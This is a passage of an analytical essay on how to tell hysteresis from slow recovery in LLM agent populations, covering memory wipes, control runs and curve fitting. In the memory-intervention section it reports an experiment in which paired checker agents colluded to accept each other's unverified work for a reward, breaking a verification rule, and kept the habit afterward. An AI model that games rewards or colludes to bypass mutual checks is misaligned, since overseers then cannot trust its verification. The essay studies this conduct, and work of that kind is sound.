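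### Autocorrelation in a community of agents

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies critical slowing down to a simulated community called CIVA, in which GPT-4o agents work in factories, exchange messages, give each other resources, attack each other and raise new members. An agent that cannot pay its daily living costs dies. The observable is the number of agents alive. Each agent keeps summaries of the last three days, and runs last up to 50 or 100 days.

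The researchers changed the agents' values through instructions in the prompt, for example telling them to reject benevolence and pursue their own advantage. In the analysis of slowing down, each agent had a 50% chance of receiving the instruction. For runs that did not collapse, the researchers measured how far the population was from its mean each day and calculated the lag-one autocorrelation of these deviations. They also estimated the distance between the population's stable size and the size below which it tends to collapse.

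| Instruction | Lag-one autocorrelation | Distance to the tipping size (agents) | Implied time for a displacement to shrink tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject tradition | 0.958 | 21.4 | 54 days |
| None | 0.985 | 19.0 | 152 days |
| Reject power | 0.989 | 11.2 | 208 days |
| Reject benevolence | 0.993 | 5.4 | 328 days |

The last column is a calculation from the linear model, in which the autocorrelation is e^(−k). Zhang and colleagues conclude that rejecting benevolence or power brings the community closer to a tipping point and rejecting tradition moves it further away. The order is the same in every column, as critical slowing down predicts. All agents had the same three-day memory window, so differences in memory length cannot explain the ranking.

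The evidence is still weak. The distances and the autocorrelations come from the same experiments, so neither independently confirms the other. The differences in autocorrelation are also small. The average run across all the experiments lasted 46 days, and three of the four recovery times implied by the autocorrelations are longer than the longest run. The experiments were therefore too short to show the community recovering at those speeds.

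High autocorrelation may arise simply because most agents alive today will be alive tomorrow, so the population changes little from day to day however strong the pull towards equilibrium. The runs also started with 3 to 33 agents, and a community still growing towards its stable size produces a smooth series with high autocorrelation. Such growth would be a transient, which is hard to distinguish from slow recovery around an equilibrium.

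The results at longer intervals do not fit a single recovery rate either. When agents rejected tradition, the linear model with a lag-one value of 0.958 predicts a correlation of 0.65 after ten days, but the measured correlation turned negative after eight to ten days. The population may have been overshooting its stable size, or the short runs may have distorted the estimate. Either way, the 54 days in the table are not a reliable return time.

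Zhang and colleagues say that they use tipping points and slowing down as an empirical diagnostic, and that the thresholds depend on the model. Their analysis is a reasonable way to rank the fragility of communities that share the same memory settings, but it does not measure how long any of them would take to recover from a shock, because it uses only the population's own fluctuations.

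## Fifth view: limit or erase memory so that recovery can be measured

On the fifth view, an experimenter who suspects that records are slowing or blocking a return to equilibrium should change the records and see whether the return changes. Ecologists and economists can rarely do anything similar, but an experimenter working with an agent population controls its memory. They can shorten the context window, switch off the notes, or restart the population many times from the same saved files, altering one record each time. Any difference that follows comes from the alteration or from chance.

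No known author proposes limiting or erasing memory as a way to measure return time, so this view is a reconstruction. The nearest experiment, in Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), used pairs of agents that checked each other's work. A rule let them accept work only after reading a complete log, but the logs were too long for the channel between them. A reward favoured accepting the work anyway, and the pairs learned to do so. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed copies of it under different conditions, with 15 histories for each of three models.

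When the reward stopped without notice, the pairs still accepted each other's unverified work in 78%, 100% and 100% of later episodes, depending on the model. Even when told that the reward had stopped, they did so in 56%, 100% and 97%. When Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped both memories, all three figures were 0%, the same as for pairs that had never received a reward.

### What each intervention removes and what it leaves

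**Capping the window** removes the oldest rounds but leaves recent ones, which may be full of reactions to the shock, and any notes or logs stored elsewhere. In a pilot with five of the saved histories and one model, Cahyono capped memory when the reward stopped. Pairs with their full history jointly accepted unverified work in 72% of the first five episodes and the same share of the next five. Pairs that remembered only five episodes did so in 24% of the first five and never after the third episode. Pairs that remembered only two episodes dropped the habit at once, although both remembered episodes came from the rewarded period.

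This is the closest known approach to timing a return under different memory settings, but it covers only five pairs. In one case, repeating the habit did not sustain it once the rewarded episodes had left the window, although agents that react more strongly could keep their habits going. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert note that short memory makes agents more vulnerable to noise, so a tight cap may make a small displacement harder to detect.

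Wiping transcripts removes the burst of defection and everything else the agents had learned about one another. It leaves the model's weights, the instructions, the stored notes and the shared log. Wiping also differs from running without memory, because the transcripts immediately start to fill again.

The wipe has to reach every agent. When Cahyono wiped only one member of each pair and stopped the reward, the wiped agent never accepted unverified work, but the other member still did in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. The wipe also has to cover the whole record. Cahyono deleted only the past messages, only the agents' private reflections or only the reasons given for their verdicts, and the agents kept accepting unverified work in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. The exception was one model that stopped when the messages were deleted. Another model's rate stayed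 near 100% whichever part was deleted.

**Deleting only the shock's record**, which seems the most precise intervention, leaves behind any memories the agent has written from that record. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a model using a common memory program wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of residue: text that an agent can still read, material from which it can reconstruct the deleted information, and influence on its decisions.

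Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, measured how much deleted information a model can reconstruct. They planted 456 secrets in long conversations and deleted every message that stated them, along with anything derived from those messages. A model given the surviving related records could still work out 85–99% of the secrets. After ten further deletions, chosen by a language model, it could work out 39–76%. The researchers had deliberately scattered clues to each secret through the conversations, so the rates for a burst of defection could be lower. Their test also measured whether a model could answer questions, but a population may ignore a fact it could work out.

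*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) describes a partial remedy for stores that record the sources of each summary. The program removes every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilds it from the remaining records. Retaliation is harder to remove. If an agent defects in round 30 because of the burst in round 20, that defection is a real event with its own entry, and no list of sources links it to the burst. To delete the consequences of the burst, an experimenter would have to decide which later defections it had caused.

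**Replacing the record with neutral text** removes its content but keeps the prompt the same length. Later reactions stay in place unless the experimenter replaces them too. Neutral text is hard to choose. For example, the invented cooperative rounds that Liu and colleagues used encouraged cooperation. Rounds copied from a control run would be better, since they show what the agents would probably have read without the shock. No known study has tried this.

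**Letting notes decay** makes an agent less likely to retrieve old ones. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, distinguishes decay from deletion because some form of the note stays in storage. Suppose a note loses 10% of its weight each round and the program ranks notes by weight times relevance. After 22 rounds the note has about a tenth of its original weight, but the program may still retrieve it if nothing else is relevant. In *MASS* (2026), a simulation of social behaviour, a new memory also strengthens older ones that resemble it, so a single new defection could revive the notes about the burst. The return time also depends partly on the decay rate the experimenter chooses, so it no longer measures only the agents.

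Clearing the shared log removes the one record that every agent can consult, but agents may write the same entries again from their private copies. The reverse problem appeared in another of Cahyono's pilots, a market with five buyers and five sellers. Sellers with wiped memories read the public record of trades and matched the old price for all ten remaining hours. However, prices stayed the same in every version of that market because no seller could gain by undercutting the others, so the pilot does not show that the public record alone was responsible.

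### A two-by-two design

The experimenter needs four groups of runs: with and without the shock, each with memory kept and with memory wiped. The wipe happens at the same round in both wiped groups. Comparing only the two shocked groups is not enough, because a wipe can change behaviour even without a shock.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose the twenty agents in the opening example go through the same burst of defection but also have a shared log. In the wiped runs, the experimenter erases the transcripts when the burst ends but leaves the log. The table shows cooperation 50 rounds later.

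| | Transcripts kept | Transcripts wiped |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 80% | 70% |
| Shock | 62% | 65% |
| Residual displacement | 18 points | 5 points |

The transcripts account for 18 − 5 = 13 points of the residual displacement. The other 5 points come from something the wipe left in place, probably the log. An experimenter who ran only the shocked groups would see cooperation rise from 62% to 65% with the wipe and conclude that the transcripts accounted for 3 points. That estimate is too low because the wipe also erased the agents' good experiences of one another, which lowered cooperation by 10 points.

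If each group has 20 runs, and runs within a group typically differ from their average by 6 points, the 13-point estimate is uncertain by about 5 points either way. The 5-point remainder is uncertain by nearly 4 points, so it would be barely distinguishable from zero. Starting all four groups from the same saved histories, as Cahyono did, can reduce this uncertainty.

The subtraction works only if cooperation has room to fall both with and without memory. If agents without memory hardly ever cooperate, a burst of defection cannot lower their cooperation much, and the displacement measured after a memory wipe will be near zero whatever the shock did. Cahyono met a related problem in a pilot market with two sellers. Fresh sellers started with prices above the monopoly level, so a wiped pair had no competitive baseline to return to.

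The design is also of little use if the wipe covers the full state. Erasing everything turns a shocked population into a new one, which must then behave like an unshocked population that has also lost everything. Cahyono's agents had only their transcripts, so their fall to 0% after a complete wipe mainly confirms that new pairs do not accept unverified work without a reward. Wiping one part at a time is more informative because it can show which part carries the displacement. Groups that stay displaced without memory would show up in the wiped column, if the wipe leaves the agents' current opinions visible.

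### The Strategic Amnesia study

*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tests whether altering an agent's memory restores cooperation. Each agent played 20 rounds against a scripted opponent that always defected. At round 14, the researchers left the record unchanged, removed the opponent's defections from it, or cut it to the last three or the last seven rounds. They used four models, with memory on or off and with or without a prompt to reflect in writing. The 3,840 "match records" are single rounds from 192 matches.

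| Change at round 14 | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change, all agents (points) | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.36 | −10.02 | −0.69 |
| Defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.06 | −4.17 | −5.95 |
| Last 3 rounds kept | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.37 | −7.04 | −1.69 |
| Last 7 rounds kept | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.04 | −9.23 | −4.86 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence of defection deepens the collapse of cooperation, because by round 14 the agents have settled into a pattern that no longer depends on that evidence. The study does not support this conclusion for recovery, because the opponent kept defecting and so the shock never ended. Defecting earned the agents more in every round, so resuming cooperation would have been a mistake.

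The figures do not support the conclusion either. Cooperation fell by almost as much in the control as in the altered conditions, and among agents with memory it fell most in the control. Agents without memory had no history to alter, yet their results differ by more than 5 points across the four conditions, which suggests how much chance contributes. The largest overall drop came from keeping seven rounds. Monoli and colleagues describe this as the deepest cut, although keeping three rounds removes more.

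Most of the fall in cooperation among agents with memory comes from the first round, when they all cooperated because they had not yet met the opponent. Over the 14 rounds before the change, these agents cooperated 16.8% of the time. Without the first round the figure is about 10.4%, compared with about 9.2% after the change, so most of their cooperation had disappeared long before the researchers altered anything.

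The most useful result is that cooperation fell by 8.26 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.65 among those that did not. Monoli and colleagues edited the history but left the reflections in place, and they suggest that the reflections, which still argued for defecting, outweighed the edited history. This is plausible and fits the finding that agents can keep a habit after losing part of their memory. A better test would have the opponent start cooperating at round 14 and would erase the reflections in half of the matches.

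### Is an agent without memory still the same system?

Removing records can also damage agents for reasons unrelated to the shock. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing agent memories into which an attacker has inserted harmful records. The method gradually lowers the weight of suspicious records and restores the weight of harmless ones. With restoration switched off, an agent that answers questions about hospital records was right 67.38% of the time, against 85.03% at the best setting. For a general question-answering agent, the figures were 38.00% and 61.20%. At the highest restoration rate tested, accuracy on hospital records fell to 66.84%. Suppressing the traces of a shock could similarly make a population worse at its task, and an experimenter might mistake that for lasting harm from the shock. Applying the same suppression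 to unshocked runs would separate the two effects.

The main objection to the fifth view is that an agent without memory is a different system, so its return time may not match that of the agent in use. Llama-3.3-70B hardly ever cooperated in the trust game without memory and always did with a one-round window, while the agents studied by Hishiki and colleagues changed in the opposite direction. If removing memory can move the equilibrium that far, a fast return without memory is weak evidence of how a population with memory would recover.

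One reply is that the two systems need not be alike, because the experimenter is studying the difference between them. If a population recovers in 10 rounds without transcripts and has not recovered after 500 rounds with them, the transcripts cause most of the delay. That is worth knowing even if nobody would ever use the population without transcripts. The comparison convincingly shows what causes a delay, but the return time of the population in use has to be measured in runs with its ordinary memory switched on.

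Varying memory in steps would help relate results from short memory to recovery with longer memory. An experimenter could shock the same population with memory windows of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, and run it without the shock at each length for comparison. If return time rises steadily with the window, the trend gives a rough forecast for somewhat longer windows. If the population returns at every window up to 10 rounds and at none above it, there is a threshold in memory length, and measurements below it cannot predict recovery above it.

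## How to tell hysteresis from slow recovery

Changing a population's memory can show what delays its return, but not whether the return would ever finish. A single measurement after the shock cannot show that either. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's written self-description and later restored the original. The trait the edit introduced scored 2.0 in an unedited control, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration. They calculated a "hysteresis ratio" of (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, which is the share of the original shift that remained. The ratio would be 0.68 at that moment whether the trait was still fading or permanent.

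Hysteresis is confused with slow recovery partly because the word has more than one sense. Engineers often raise and lower an input, plot the output against it, and call the result hysteresis if the two paths form a loop. Morris points out in *What is Hysteresis?* that such loops can have various causes. Faraj Rabbah and Chow (2020) use a stricter criterion, which requires a system to have more than one stable equilibrium. This distinction matters for return time because a system that merely lags will eventually come back.

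Five tests help to separate hysteresis from slow recovery, and the simplest is to keep watching.

### Watching for longer

The experimenter should count time from the end of the shock, give every shocked population the same number of rounds, and keep doubling that number. In the table, three populations each have 14.7 points left to recover at round 50.

| Rounds after the shock | Exponential recovery, k = 0.02 | Power-law recovery, 1/√t | Settled |
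|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 14.7 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 14.7 |
| 400 | below 0.1 | 5.2 | 14.7 |

If the gap shrinks with each doubling, the population had not yet settled at the earlier measurement, although it could still stop short of full recovery. If the gap stays the same through several doublings, a second stable condition becomes more likely, but a very long transient or a metastable state that has yet to end could also explain it. If the gap grows, a stored note may have resurfaced or the population may be relapsing, and the experimenter should check the records before fitting any curve.

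### Starting from both sides

The experimenter can start a second set of populations on the opposite side of the supposed equilibrium. If the shocked groups start at 15% cooperation, for example, the others could start at 95% under the same payoffs and instructions. With one equilibrium and a recovery rate of 0.02 per round, the 80-point gap shrinks to about 11 points after 100 rounds, and the two sets continue to approach each other. The equilibrium lies between them, so the experimenter does not need to know its exact old value. If the two sets stop moving while still far apart, the population probably has two stable states.

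De Marzo and colleagues ran this kind of test by starting groups from seven levels of support. Gemma 3 27B groups ended on renewable energy rather than fossil fuels from every starting level, so there was no sign of a second stable state. On the gender pair, the side Gemma groups ended on depended on where they started, while Llama 3.1 8B groups ended on the same side from every start. Whether a second stable state appeared therefore depended on the model as well as the question.

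The test is harder to set up for agents with transcripts. An experimenter cannot simply set cooperation to 95%, because agents act on what they have read and many different histories would produce that rate. Forcing cooperation for five rounds and inserting fifty invented cooperative rounds create different starting points, and using both would show whether the result depends on the method. Two populations may also reach the same cooperation rate while their transcripts still differ, so the runs should continue for a while after the rates match.

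### Varying the size and duration of the shock

In a linear system with one equilibrium, doubling the shock doubles the displacement at every later moment, and the system recovers from a shock of any size. In a bistable system, most runs do not return once the shock passes a threshold. To look for a threshold, the experimenter can record the share of runs that return by a fixed deadline for shocks of several sizes. A sudden drop in that share between two neighbouring sizes suggests a threshold. If the drop moves to a larger shock size when the test is repeated with a later deadline, the apparent threshold was partly an effect of the time allowed.

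A very small shock cannot reveal a threshold that only a larger one would cross. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) reports 81 cases in which a population had agreed on a label and one agent was then forced, once, to use a different one. Recovery was typically immediate, and no population switched labels. The forced choice added an average of 1.08 rounds of disagreement in 73 of the cases and 1.25 in the other 8, where the agents' underlying scores had not fully converged. A larger or longer disturbance might still have caused a switch.

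The duration of a perturbation can matter as much as its size. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which relying on AI tools gradually erodes people's own skills. In the model, skills recover after a short period of heavy use, but a long enough period pushes them below a threshold, and they then decline to zero even when the original conditions return. For agents, a longer perturbation also fills more of the record. Five rounds of forced defection replace half of a ten-round window, and ten rounds replace all of it.

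An experiment in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) best illustrates the difficulty. It simulated an online discussion of abortion among 200 agents modelled on Reddit users, most of them in favour. Another 80 agents always argued against, and left at round 10, 20 or 30 of a 50-round run. The paper reports that opinion reverted rapidly towards the baseline when the 80 left at round 10, but kept part of the shift when they left at round 20. When they left at round 30, the outcome was statistically equivalent to that of a run in which they stayed to the end. He and colleagues infer that, beyond some threshold of exposure, the new opinions sustain themselves.

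However, the populations with the longest exposure also had the least time to recover. The three groups had 40, 30 and 20 rounds left after the withdrawal. A model with one equilibrium and no threshold can produce the same pattern, for example if opposition moves towards a level 19.2 points above the baseline while the 80 agents are present and back towards the baseline after they leave, both at a rate of 0.05 per round.

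| Round of withdrawal | Rounds to recover | Reported excess opposition | Model at round 50 | Model after 40 rounds of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1 point | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 30 | no figure | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 20 | 5.5 points | 5.5 | 2.0 |

The model's two free parameters were fitted to the two reported figures, so the agreement is not evidence that the model is right. It does show that the figures can be explained without a threshold. The model also predicts an excess of 17.7 points if the 80 agents stay to the end, while He and colleagues report 12.5 in their main experiment. They describe the 5.5-point and 12.5-point outcomes as equivalent, although the first is less than half the second. Differences between runs may account for this discrepancy. Continuing the round-30 group to round 70 would give it the same 40 rounds to recover as the round-10 group. The model predicts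 that its excess would fall to 2 points by then, whereas a self-sustaining shift would stay near 5.5.

He et al. also describe the round-10 result in two ways. In one section they call it a rapid reversion towards the baseline, and in another they give it as an example of opinions that do not revert, with a remaining effect of 1%. That effect amounts to two of the 200 agents. With a baseline of 7.5% opposed, the number opposed would vary by about four agents from run to run even if every agent answered independently. The round-10 result is therefore as consistent with a complete return as with a small lasting shift.

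### Raising and lowering the pressure at several speeds

An experimenter can gradually increase some pressure on the population and then decrease it, instead of applying a single shock. The pressure might be the reward for defecting or the number of agents with fixed opinions. *Hysteresis in Adiabatic Dynamical Systems*, an introduction to the mathematics, describes a more careful method, which is to fix the pressure, choose a starting state, wait for the system to settle, and repeat for every level. It explains that when waiting takes too long or the starting state cannot be reset, experimenters may be tempted to change the pressure slowly and hope that the speed doesn't matter.

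The speed does matter, even with only one equilibrium. Let the pressure p rise by v per round, and let the observable x follow it at recovery rate k:

dx/dt = −k(x − p).

After the first few rounds, x rises as fast as p but trails it by a constant distance L. Substituting x = p − L gives v = kL, so L = v/k. With k = 0.1 and v = 0.02, x is 0.2 below the pressure on the way up and 0.2 above it on the way down, so the two paths are 0.4 apart. This gap appears even though the population has only one equilibrium at every pressure and would reach it if the ramp stopped. Halving the ramp speed reduces the gap to 0.2.

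A bistable population switches back at a different pressure from the one at which it first switched, however slowly the pressure changes. In the conformity model with b = 2, where the pressure is the bias h towards A, a group that supports B switches to A only when h exceeds 0.27, and switches back only when h reaches −0.27, a gap of 0.53. The table gives the gap between the pressures at which the observable crosses the same midpoint on the way up and on the way down. The figures for the bistable group come from solving the model's equation numerically, counting one update per agent as a round.

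| Ramp speed per round | One equilibrium, k = 0.1 | Two stable conditions, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Approaching zero | 0 | 0.53 |

Dhar and Sabhapandit (2025), in *Hysteresis in magnets*, review results on the same contrast in magnets. When there is one equilibrium, the area of the loop is proportional to the speed of a slow sweep. In a simple bistable model without noise, the area shrinks toward a positive constant as the sweep slows. The excess over that constant is proportional to the two-thirds power of the speed, so halving the speed removes about 37% of it.

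A real hysteresis loop can be caused entirely by the speed of the sweep. *Scaling of hysteresis loops at phase transitions into a quasiabsorbing state* (2007) reports loops in a simulation and in a fluid driven by a changing voltage. The researchers attributed both to the sweep, since neither system had the kind of transition that would make a loop permanent. In *Dynamic Hysteresis Across a Dissipative Multi-Mode Phase Transition* (2023), theory predicts that the loop area halves whenever the sweep takes twice as long, and the measured area fell by about 45%. The researchers wanted to run slower sweeps but could not because their system kept losing atoms.

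With only a few speeds, the estimate of the zero-speed gap depends on the assumed law. From the gaps of 0.78 and 0.69 in the table, a two-thirds power law gives 0.54, close to the true value of 0.53, and a linear law gives 0.60. *Universal scaling laws for dynamical-thermal hysteresis* (2026) reports that thermal fluctuations change the exponent from two-thirds to one-third below a certain speed, and a one-third power would give 0.34. All three estimates are well above zero, so the evidence that a gap remains is stronger than the evidence for its size. Very fast sweeps can instead understate hysteresis, because a population that barely has time to move traces only a small loop.

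Dhar and Sabhapandit warn that the literature has often failed to separate systems with noise from those without it. Without noise, the gap approaches a fixed width as the sweep slows, but with noise, a finite system can escape its metastable state if the sweep is slow enough, so the loop closes. A group of 20 conformist agents escapes a wrong consensus in about 200 updates per agent at a bias of 0.1. If the bias rose by only 0.0001 per round, such a group would usually have switched before reaching 0.1, and the gap would fall below 0.2. An experimenter should therefore look for a range of speeds over which the gap hardly changes, but should not expect that range to extend to zero speed.

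If the record is append-only, slowing the sweep may not shrink the loop. In the second view's model, the recovery rate k is (1 − g)/n, where n is the number of rounds on record. Halving the sweep speed v doubles the length of the record at each pressure, which halves k and leaves the lag v/k unchanged. If the record is short at the start, a sweep of 200 rounds and one of 2,000 rounds trace nearly the same loop, although the population has only one equilibrium. The speed test works as intended only if the memory window is short compared with the sweep. Otherwise, the experimenter has to stop the ramp at one pressure and watch whether the two paths converge.

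De Marzo and colleagues ran their conformity sweep at only one speed. Its three cycles gave similar loops, but without a second speed we can't tell how much of the loops' width comes from lag. If a step in the sweep is one agent's turn, as in their other simulations, each of the 50 agents had about one turn per level before the measurements began, so lag could widen the loop noticeably. Their other experiments also point to two stable conditions, so a slower sweep would mainly improve the estimates of the tipping points.

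### Loop areas in two studies of agents

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) reports hysteresis in an agent with an artificial mood. At each turn, a program outside the model rates the emotional tone of the conversation, updates a mood score, and describes the score to the model in its prompt. A setting, μ, controls the mood's inertia. A fixed 25-turn conversation becomes hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan measured the area between the curves of the mood's fall and rise, and ran each version five times.

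| Version | Loop area | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0 | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| μ = 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| μ = 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

The update rule suggests that most of this is lag. At μ = 0, the new mood equals the tone of the previous turn, so the rule adds only a one-turn delay, yet the loop area is still 4.36. With more inertia, the mood overshoots the tone and swings back. If the tone stayed constant, the swings would shrink by a factor of √μ per turn and the mood would settle at that tone, its only resting point. At μ = 0.8, the swings take about 21 turns to shrink tenfold. At μ = 0.95, they take about 90 turns, and a full swing lasts 28. The conciliatory part of the conversation lasted only 12 turns, so the agent with the most inertia did not have time to settle. Subaharan acknowledges that longer dialogues may show eventual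 recovery in this case.

Subaharan also measures the area unusually, comparing the fall and the rise over time, whereas a standard loop plots the state against the pressure. A difference in how quickly the conversation worsened and improved would therefore add to the area. The conversation also turned friendly at turn 14, which pushed the agents in the opposite direction, so they were not recovering on their own.

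Lag may not be the whole explanation, because the mood also influences the text that the program rates next. A low mood could produce gloomy replies that keep the mood low, and if this feedback were strong enough, it would create a second stable state. The feedback clearly has some effect, since the version with μ = 0 recovered in every run and the version without a stored mood never recovered. Starting some agents in a good mood and others in a bad one, then keeping the other speaker neutral for several hundred turns, would show whether the agents' moods converge.

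Wu and Huang (2026), in *CrystalMem*, measure a different kind of hysteresis, which involves changes in how much storage an agent has for its memories. They cut the storage in stages from 100% to 25% and then restored it in stages, testing the agent's performance at each of the seven points. They report loop area and residual deficit separately. Loop area is the difference between performance as storage fell and as it rose, averaged over the whole cycle, while residual deficit is the performance still missing once full storage is restored. An agent that deletes its least recently used memories had a loop area of 0.209 and a deficit of 17.6 points out of 100. Their own system, which compresses memories and later rebuilds them, had a loop area of 0.013 and a deficit of 0.5 points.

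Either of the two measures can be zero when the other is not. Suppose an agent scores 60, 56, 50 and 40 as its storage falls to 25%. The table gives three hypothetical recoveries.

| Score on return to 50%, 75% and 100% storage | Loop area | Residual deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 56, 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 45, 53, 60 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 51, 56, 58 | 0 | 2 points |

In the second row, the agent lags but fully recovers. In the third, it does slightly better than before at 50% and worse at 100%, and the two differences cancel. Wu and Huang's formula adds signed differences, so the area can be zero even when the return doesn't retrace the original path, contrary to what they write. In their own results, when they replaced the system's rule for choosing which memories to compress with a simpler one, the loop area stayed at 0.015 while the deficit rose from 0.7 to 2.2 points.

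The residual deficit is the more useful measure of return, but it also depends on time. Wu and Huang prove a minimum expected deficit for agents that can only keep or delete memories, which depends on how likely the agent is to come across the deleted information again during recovery. If each lost item had a 10% chance of reappearing at each stage, 73% would still be missing after three stages but only 12% after twenty. The experiment had a single cycle with three stages of recovery, so some of the deficit could be slow recovery. Holding the storage at 100% for longer would show how much. The experiment tested individual agents' abilities, so it does not measure how a group recovers.

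### Comparing curve fits

The remaining test uses the recovery curve itself. The experimenter fits three formulas to the displacement after the shock:

- an exponential, x(t) = x₀e^(−kt), which implies a complete return at a constant rate;
- a power law, x(t) = At^(−a), which implies a return that keeps slowing down;
- a plateau, x(t) = c + (x₀ − c)e^(−kt), which implies that a gap of c remains.

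A good fit is weak evidence for either formula, because the two can give almost identical values over the rounds used to fit them. The power-law population from the earlier table has a remaining gap of 14.7 points at round 50, 10.4 at round 100 and 8.5 at round 150. The plateau formula passes through all three values and gives a permanent gap of 7.0 points. At round 200 it predicts 7.6 points and the true gap is 7.4, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. At round 400 it still predicts 7.0, but the true gap is 5.2 and shrinking.

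The experimenter should therefore fit the formulas to the early rounds and compare how well they predict much later ones. If the plateau formula predicts them best, and its estimate of c stays the same as rounds are added, the gap is probably not closing on that timescale. If the estimate of c falls each time the run is extended, the recovery is probably still under way.

The experimenter should fit individual runs as well as their average. If each run escapes a stuck state suddenly and at a random time, the average can look like a smooth recovery.

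### What a finite run can support

No finite run can prove that a displacement is permanent, even if the population passes every test above. Proving permanence would require a proof about the process itself, which a finite set of answers from a language model cannot provide.

An experiment can support only a bounded claim. Suppose researchers shock 20 populations of 50 agents and observe them for 1,000 rounds, and none returns. A careful report would read: "None of 20 populations returned to within 4 points of reference cooperation in the 1,000 rounds after the shock ended, with a memory window of ten rounds." The claim should name the observable, because a population that has recovered its cooperation rate may still have altered records.

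The result also limits how likely a return is. If each population had more than a 14% chance of returning within 1,000 rounds, there would be less than a 5% chance that none of the 20 returned. If the chance of return is the same in every round, as it roughly is for a metastable group without memory, the average wait is probably at least 6,700 rounds. Records can change the chance of return over time, so for agents with memory it is safer to report only the 14% limit.

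"Hysteresis" is a reasonable description when, through repeated doublings of the observation time, populations from different starting points stay apart and the threshold shock size stays the same. A study that uses the word should still state its observation time. If a study shows only a gap at the end of a short run, "incomplete recovery after 50 rounds" is more accurate.

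## What to compare against when the population would have changed anyway

A gap that never closes is evidence of hysteresis only if the experimenter measures it from the right level. The level just before the shock is the wrong reference if the population would have moved away from it anyway. Suppose that 60% of the agents cooperate before a burst of forced defection. The burst lowers cooperation to 30%, and fifty rounds later it has risen to 50%, apparently 10 points short of recovery. Meanwhile, cooperation in a control run, which has the same conditions but no shock, has drifted from 60% to 50%. The shocked population has therefore returned to where it would have been without the shock.

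The table gives values for the rounds in between. The control run loses 0.2 points a round, and the gap between the two populations shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per round, as in the linear model.

| Rounds after the shock | Control run | Shocked population | Gap to the old level | Gap to the control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 58% | 47% | 13 | 11 |
| 20 | 56% | 51.9% | 8.1 | 4.1 |
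| 30 | 54% | 52.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 49.8% | 10.2 | 0.2 |

If "recovered" means within 4 points of the control run, the return time is 20 rounds. If it means within 4 points of the old level, there is no return time. The population gets closest at round 27, when it is 7.4 points from the old level, and then moves away again. An experimenter without a control run might wrongly report a relapse or a second stable state.

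Upward drift causes the opposite error. If the control run rises from 60% to 70% while the shocked population returns to 60%, the shocked population has regained its old level but is still 10 points below where it would have been without the shock. Wu and Huang's residual deficit compares an agent's final score with its own earlier score, so it would not account for drift in either direction.

### Running the control

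The control agents should start from a copy of the same saved files as the shocked agents. While the shocked agents play five rounds of forced defection, the control agents should play five ordinary rounds, so both records have the same length. Copies drift apart by chance, so the reference should be the average of several control runs at the same round. Even this comparison doesn't help if cooperation drifts to zero with or without the shock.

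*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro et al., 2026) uses paired runs to test the memory of single agents. Its benchmark gives an agent 50 sessions of conversation that contain planted facts, and checks at intervals what the agent can recall. In some runs, the researchers replaced the model that maintains the memory at session 30, and they compared each of these with a run without the replacement. When GPT-4o-mini kept the memory as a summary, 88% of the planted facts were missing by session 50, and the replacement changed the loss by only 3 points. When Claude Haiku 4.5 kept a memory that it repeatedly consolidated, 30% were missing, and the replacement increased the loss by a further 64 points. Comparing memory before and after session 30 could have shown heavy losses in both cases, but the replacement caused a large loss only in the second.

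*ContinuityBench* applies the same principle to single tasks. It runs an agent without interruption, then interrupts it at controlled points in other runs and lets it resume the task.

### Evidence that undisturbed agents drift

Populations of agents can change a good deal when nobody disturbs them. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk with no task, topic or reward. The agents spoke in random order each round, and their prompts contained the recent conversation and older exchanges retrieved from storage. The researchers converted the text of every ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measured the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 when they point in the same direction.

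Kong and colleagues ran conversations between agents for 1,000 rounds, three times with each of five models. The conversations moved away from their opening at first and then nearly stopped moving, and the average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was only 0.192. The agents kept using new words, but their range of topics narrowed. By a measure based on how evenly the text spread over topics, a ten-round stretch covered the equivalent of 2.4 topics in the first 100 rounds and 1.6 in the last 100. Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse. It also appeared in their 200-round runs testing thirteen ways of preventing it, none of which worked reliably. Removing memory from groups of GPT-4-mini agents reduced the diversity of their text further, so an experimenter who erases the agents' memory still needs a control run.

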